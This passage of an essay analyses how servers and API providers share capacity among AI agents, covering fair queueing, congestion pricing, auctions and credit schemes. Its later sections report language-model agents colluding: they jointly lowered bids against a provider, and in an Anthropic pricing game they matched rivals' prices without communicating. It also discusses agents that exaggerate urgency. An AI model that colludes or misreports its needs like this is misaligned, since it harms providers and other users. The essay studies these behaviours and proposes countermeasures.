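| Equal shares | done at 6 | done at 10 | done at 18 | 11.3 |
| One at a time | done at 2 | done at 6 | done at 18 | 8.7 |

No job finishes later than under equal shares, and the average finishing time falls by almost a quarter. But the second method requires the server to know the length of each job in advance. Asking the agents would bring back the incentive to lie that max-min fairness removes, because a greedy agent would claim that its job was short. The server could instead predict each job's length and move a job back in the order once it exceeds the prediction. An agent could still gain by presenting one long job as several short ones, unless the server adds up the work of each account.

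*SMetric* (2026) also moves away from single requests and schedules agents by session. *HiveMind* coordinates only one operator's agents. Most agents in its larger tests failed without a scheduler, so operators have a selfish reason to use one, but the scheduler doesn't protect other operators' agents.

### Whether enforcement can replace the norm

Shenker thought that network designers should control only the switches, choose a good scheduling rule and let users do what suits them, so that the network doesn't depend on users' cooperation. One reason was that Shenker expected widespread cheating, which included opening several TCP connections at once. The other two reasons apply even if everyone is honest. A mandatory rule for senders would have to stay the same for years while users' needs changed. It would also require users to state in advance how they weigh speed against delay, when most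 can only tell whether things are better or worse than a few minutes ago. An operator who tells an agent to "finish fast" is in a similar position.

The simulations by Demers and colleagues support part of this view. Senders that backed off got less than senders that did not when they shared a first-come, first-served router, but more when the router used fair queueing. A scheduler can therefore make it in a sender's own interest to follow a norm of yielding.

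But the same simulations show that senders still have to back off. When six file transfers with old-fashioned flow control overloaded a router, fair queueing alone left useful traffic 12% below the maximum possible, because the senders kept transmitting packets that the router had to drop. Fair queueing gives senders a reason to slow down, but Demers and colleagues concluded that it does not provide adequate congestion control by itself.

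Scheduling also requires a gatekeeper that receives all the competing requests. A Wi-Fi channel in its usual mode has none, since two frames that collide are lost before any scheduler could put them in order. Nagle recommended fair queueing mainly for choke points, such as the router between a local network and a long-distance one, and did not claim that it would make a whole network fair. The gatekeeper must also be able to identify the user behind each request, because a user who can easily create many identities gets a fair share for each one.

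Refusing a request also uses resources. The redialling devices that Nagle described did harm because setting up a call uses scarce equipment even if the call fails. Suppose a server needs 100 milliseconds to serve a request and 1 millisecond to refuse one. With no refusals, it serves 10 requests a second. If 20 agents each poll it 30 times a second, as agents did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, it spends about 0.6 seconds of every second on refusals and serves only 4 requests. With 34 such agents, it serves none. The scheduler can divide the remaining time fairly, and it can count refused requests against an agent's share, as Demers and colleagues did with dropped packets. Neither measure recovers the lost time unless the agents respond by polling less. Filtering requests before they reach the server would reduce the time it spends on refusals, so it could withstand more agents.

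Even perfectly fair schedulers can waste work when a job passes through several services. Suppose agents A and B share a search service that handles 60 queries a minute. A needs only searches, but B has to follow each search with a call to a database that accepts 10 calls a minute. If both send as many queries as they can, the search service gives each 30. B can use only 10 of its results, so together they get 40 useful searches a minute. If B sent only 10 queries, A could have 50 and all 60 searches would be useful. The search service cannot detect that a third of its work is wasted, because it has no information about the database. B can detect the waste, but has no reason to slow down unless it is penalized for unused searches.

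API providers can limit greedy agents more easily than most gatekeepers can, because all requests pass through them, their customers have accounts, and refusing a request usually takes far less computation than running a large model. Within such a service, a scheduler like the Virtual Token Counter can achieve most of what a norm of yielding would, even with agents that ignore norms. The norm is still needed for public websites without accounts, shared radio channels, and jobs that depend on several independent services.

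Equal shares can also be wrong when some tasks are more urgent than others. If one agent is fixing a hospital's booking system and another is sorting holiday photographs, both users might agree that the first should go ahead. Agents that follow a norm of yielding could arrange this if they knew about each other's tasks. A scheduler that only counts tokens can't identify the more urgent task, and if it relied on agents to report urgency, a greedy agent would always report that its requests were urgent.

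## Prices, auctions and credits

An agent has less reason to exaggerate its urgency if going first costs money. A price can also make an agent consider the delay it causes others. *Pricing the Internet* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1993) gives the example of a congested network where one user, Sally, sends a packet that crowds out another user's. The other user, Elena, suffers the delay, and Sally pays nothing for causing it.

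One remedy is to charge each user for the delay that their traffic causes others. Suppose a request occupies a busy server for a second, delaying 30 other requests by a second each, and the user behind each delayed request would pay 0.1 cents to avoid the wait. The delay charge should then be 3 cents. An agent with an urgent task will pay it, while an agent that can wait until night will do so. On an idle server, the request delays nobody, so there should be no delay charge.

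MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994) give a general formula in *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*. Let *n* users share a capacity *K*, let *X* be their total use, and let *D*(*X*/*K*) be what the delay costs each of them. One more unit of use raises each user's cost by *D*′(*X*/*K*)/*K*, where *D*′ is the slope of *D*, so the price should be

*p* = *nD*′(*X*/*K*)/*K*.

Without the price, a user notices only its own share of this cost, which is 1/*n* of the total. The price also helps the provider decide when to expand. If each server earns $6 an hour in congestion fees and another would cost $2 an hour to run, adding one is worthwhile. MacKie-Mason and Varian thought social norms could also limit congestion in small groups that interact repeatedly, but often fail among millions of users.

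A provider can make polling expensive by charging for every request, including those it refuses. At a hundredth of a cent per attempt, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have cost $240, or about $2 for each accepted job.

The provider rarely knows how much its users would pay to avoid delay, but an auction can reveal it. *Pricing the Internet* proposes a "smart market" that would price congestion in real time. In such an auction, each request includes a bid, the server admits the highest bidders, and they all pay the same price. Suppose the server has room for three requests, five agents bid 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1 cents, and the price is the highest losing bid. The top three bidders get in and pay 4 cents each. The agent that bid 5 cents would gain nothing by bidding 8, and if it bid 3 it would lose a place worth more to it than the 4-cent price.

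Honest bidding is therefore best for an agent with one request, but not always for an agent with several. If a single agent had made the three highest bids, it would do better to drop the third and get two places at 1 cent each instead of three at 4 cents each.

### Kelly's proportional rule

The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a simpler auction in 1997 for a resource that users can divide. Agent *i* bids an amount of money *wᵢ*, pays it, and receives

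*C* × *wᵢ*/(the sum of all bids),

where *C* is the capacity. Everyone pays the same price per unit, which is the sum of the bids divided by *C*. When requests are free, proportional division rewards agents for asking for more than they need. Under Kelly's rule, a larger claim costs more.

Suppose two agents share a server that handles 90 requests a minute. Each request is worth 2 cents to agent 1 and 1 cent to agent 2. The Nash equilibrium, per minute, is:

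| | Bid | Requests received | Value of the requests | Gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 40 cents | 60 | 120 cents | 80 cents |
| Agent 2 | 20 cents | 30 | 30 cents | 10 cents |

If agent 1 raised its bid to 60 cents, it would get 67.5 requests. The extra 7.5 requests would be worth 15 cents to it but would cost 20 cents, so it does not raise its bid. Agent 2 cannot profit by changing its bid either.

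Giving all 90 requests to agent 1 would produce the most value, 180 cents. The equilibrium produces only 150, a loss of 17%. Kelly had shown that no value is lost if agents treat the price as fixed. Agent 1 would then bid more as long as a request cost less than 2 cents, and agent 2 would stop bidding once it cost more than 1. But a large buyer can see that its own bid raises the price of everything it buys, so it bids less and leaves some capacity to an agent that values it less.

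Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* that this kind of strategic bidding never loses more than 25% of the best possible total value. The worst case has one keen agent, to which the whole resource is worth 1, and a great many small agents that value it less. If the keen agent ends up with a share *s*, equilibrium requires the small agents to value the resource at 1 − *s*. The total value is then

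*s* + (1 − *s*)²,

which is lowest at *s* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. With only two agents the loss cannot exceed about 17%, so the example above is nearly the worst case for two.

The proof assumes that capacity is fixed, that more capacity always has some value to an agent, and that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The last assumption fails for an agent whose job is worthless until its final call succeeds. Agents must also know one another's valuations, an assumption that *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) calls essential, but AI agents that serve strangers will seldom know them. If the provider can add capacity at a cost, the worst-case loss rises to about 34%, according to *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*.

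Johari and Tsitsiklis extended the 25% limit to users that need several resources and bid for each separately, such as an agent whose job needs both a search service and a database. There may then be no equilibrium. If the search service has capacity to spare, at least one agent is paying for searches it cannot use and will lower its bid. Bids keep falling until nobody bids anything, and then nobody gets any searches. Johari and Tsitsiklis solved this by letting users request a resource's capacity for free when nobody else is paying for it.

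### Language models as bidders

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language-model agents bid for a resource under Kelly's rule. The agents ran on Gemini Pro, and the researchers report similar results with other models. Each agent bid in a separate session without access to the others' reasoning. In the two-agent version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, which is worth 1, for a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

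The agents' play depended on the prompt:

- When the prompt told agents to maximise their gain in the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium.
- When it told them to maximise their total gain over several rounds, they changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they happened to start.
- When it did not mention the number of rounds, their play was unstable and varied by model.
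- When it explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell by the same factor, the agents cut their bids together and came close to the highest joint gain.

In one game with the last prompt, agent 1 bid 0.1 and agent 2 bid 0.2. Agent 1 got a third of the resource and gained about 0.57, more than the 0.5 it had at equilibrium. It kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that agent 2 would probably match it and that each would then gain 0.9.

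Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to a concern for fairness that appears in the agents' written reasoning. They model an agent as maximising its own gain, plus θ times the others' gains, minus a penalty that grows with the difference between its action and theirs. When they fitted this model to a second game, in which firms choose how much to produce, θ rose from 0 to 1 within five rounds as the agents made concessions to each other. It fell to 0 after the researchers staged a betrayal, recovered after an apology, and fell again as the last round approached.

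The prompt is a simpler explanation for the low bids. It told agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, to match an opponent that did the same, and to punish one that exploited them. The model can also fit almost any behaviour, because θ and the penalty weight can both change every round.

This cooperation also doesn't make better use of the resource. Two agents with equal valuations each get half of it whether they both bid 0.5 or both bid 0.1, and the total value is 2 in both cases. The lower bids only move 0.8 from the provider to the bidders. Yao and colleagues describe the result as the social optimum because they count only the bidders' gains, but from the provider's side it is collusion.

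### Credits for giving up capacity

An agent's needs can vary a great deal from one hour to the next. Max-min fairness is strategy-proof, but when a scheduler applies it afresh in each period, it ignores what users gave up earlier. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) designed *Karma* to correct this with credits:

1. Every user has a fair share of the resource, and a fixed fraction α of that share is guaranteed. The rest goes into a common pool, and users receive free credits each round in return.
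2. A user that needs less than its guaranteed share lends the remainder. It earns one credit for each unit that somebody else uses.
3. A user that needs more than its guaranteed share borrows, at one credit per unit.
4. If there isn't enough for all borrowers, those with the most credits go first. If there is more than enough, the lenders with the fewest credits lend first.

In their example, users A, B and C share six units for five rounds. Each user has a fair share of two units and a guaranteed share of one, and starts with six credits. Each needs ten units over the five rounds, but C needs nine of its ten in the last two. The table lists allocations and credits in the order A, B, C.

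| Round | Max-min fairness | *Karma* | Credits after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 10, 9, 5 | 8, 8, 8 | |

Both methods allocate 24 units, but under max-min fairness A gets twice as much as C. The guaranteed share also limits how much a user with many credits can take from the others. In round 4, A and B still get one unit each.

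Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that a user can never increase its total useful allocation by claiming to need more than it does. The extra units are no use to it, and taking them lowers its priority later. Claiming to need less can increase the total, because giving up capacity now raises the user's priority in later rounds. The gain is at most 50%, and the user would have to know everyone's future needs to be sure of it. With *n* users, a wrong guess can reduce the user's allocation by a factor of (*n* + 2)/2, which is 3 for four users. A group that colludes can at most double its useful allocation by under-reporting.

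These proofs cover only α = 0, where nobody has a guaranteed share, while the main tests used α = 0.5. The tests replayed 15 minutes of memory demand from 100 customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company. Max-min fairness and *Karma* both used about 95% of the memory. Relative to what each needed, the best-off user got four times as much as the worst-off under max-min fairness and 1.5 times as much under *Karma*. Users that had always claimed at least their fair share did 17% to 60% better when they switched to reporting honestly.

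Zahedi and Freeman (2026) point out in *Credit Fairness* that *Karma* is not fully strategy-proof and that, with some values of α, a user can end up with less than if it had kept its own share instead of joining. They also prove that no rule that treats all users alike can at once be strategy-proof, leave no useful capacity idle and always give lenders priority in getting back what they lent. Their own rule, LendRecoup, gives up full strategy-proofness. A user cannot gain from a lie in the same round but may gain from it later.

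With credits, an AI agent that postpones a batch job during a busy hour would earn priority for its next urgent one. But *Karma* assumes that a need unmet in one round disappears, while an agent's unfinished job usually carries over to the next round. The scheme also works best with long-lived accounts, because a newcomer starts with the average number of credits. If accounts are free, a user that has spent its credits could open a new account.

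### What AI providers and websites charge

AI providers combine caps on usage with paid priority. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed on GPT-5.6 Sol, with consistent speed even at peak times. The service was called Priority processing until July 30, 2026. OpenAI also has an Ultrafast tier for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. Microsoft's *priority processing* targets more than 100 tokens per second for GPT-5.5 and more than 50 for GPT-5.4. Microsoft moves GPT-5.4 requests with very long prompts to the standard service and charges the standard rate.

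DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for other firms, says that a busy server puts paid priority requests at the front of the queue and keeps accepting them after it has begun to refuse ordinary requests with a 429 error. When the server is idle, both kinds of request get the same service.

Paid priority gives agents with urgent work a legitimate way to go first, but unlike a congestion price, a fixed surcharge does not rise with the delay that a request causes. The advantage also shrinks as more users buy priority, and disappears if everyone does. Selling priority gives the provider less incentive to keep the standard service fast, because customers have little reason to pay extra if it is never slow. MacKie-Mason and Varian showed that competition between many providers would push prices towards the true cost of congestion, but they expected a monopoly or a few large firms to charge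 more.

Some websites have started to charge crawlers. Cloudflare introduced Pay per Crawl as a private test in July 2025. A site can let a crawler in for free, block it or set a flat price per request. A crawler that has not agreed to pay receives the status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. At a tenth of a cent per page, Amazon would have owed PatronView about $117 a day for the 117,000 pages its crawler read.

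A flat price is the same at night as at the busiest hour, so it encourages crawler operators to read fewer pages but not to read them at quieter times. It also gives operators another reason to disguise their crawlers, since only crawlers that identify themselves can be billed. There seems to be little public evidence of how much operators have paid this way. Wikimedia's licensing deals are better evidence that some AI companies will pay for access, but those are negotiated contracts, not charges per page.

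### Objections to charging

A price measures what someone will pay, which depends on wealth as well as urgency. A student with a deadline in an hour may have only 5 cents to spare for a request, while a company sorting old photographs can easily pay 50. MacKie-Mason and Varian reply that the problem is the distribution of wealth, not pricing. They suggest giving poorer users vouchers, much like food stamps, or providing a basic service free of charge. Users who can wait would pay little or nothing in any case. These measures help the student only if the vouchers are large enough to outbid the company.

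A more direct answer is to use credits that money cannot buy. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested a different scheme, also called karma, in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*. They repeatedly paired people at random to compete for a resource that each person needed more urgently at some times than others. The participants bid credits they could not trade, and the credits passed from those who got the resource to those who yielded. Almost everyone did better than under random allocation, even though many bids differed noticeably from the theoretical best. An API provider could run such a scheme among its customers.

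Agents may also spend their users' money carelessly. Yao and colleagues saw unstable bidding when the prompt left out the number of rounds, which is a reason not to let the model decide how much to spend. An operator can instead set a maximum price per call and a budget per job in ordinary code. If the limit is 5 cents and the price rises to 8, the agent waits, as intended. However, a price has no effect on users who pay a flat monthly subscription unless the company running the agent passes the cost on to them or limits the agent.

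Bidders can collude, as the agents with the suggestive prompt did, but models can also collude without such a prompt. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents competing as sellers. The agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list, even when they could not talk. Bidders that can see each other's bids could do the same.

When agents collude to bid low, a member of the group can gain by outbidding the others. In the two-agent game of Yao and colleagues, an agent that bid 0.35 against a partner's 0.1 would get 78% of the resource and gain 1.21, instead of the 0.9 it would gain by also bidding 0.1. The provider can make it harder for the other agents to notice and punish a higher bid by publishing only the total of the bids. In the experiments, groups of more than two agents failed to cooperate when they saw only the total, although their bids became erratic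 instead of settling at the equilibrium. A minimum price would also limit what agents can gain by colluding.

Metering was a serious obstacle when MacKie-Mason and Varian wrote, because the main American internet backbone carried over a billion packets a day and recording each one separately would have been far too expensive. They proposed billing from a sample of the packets and charging only during congestion. Metering is easier for AI providers, which already count the tokens in each request for billing. A small website that wants to charge crawlers a tenth of a cent per page has no billing system, and the fee on a card payment would far exceed the price of the page. It needs an intermediary that adds up thousands of small charges and bills each crawler's operator once.
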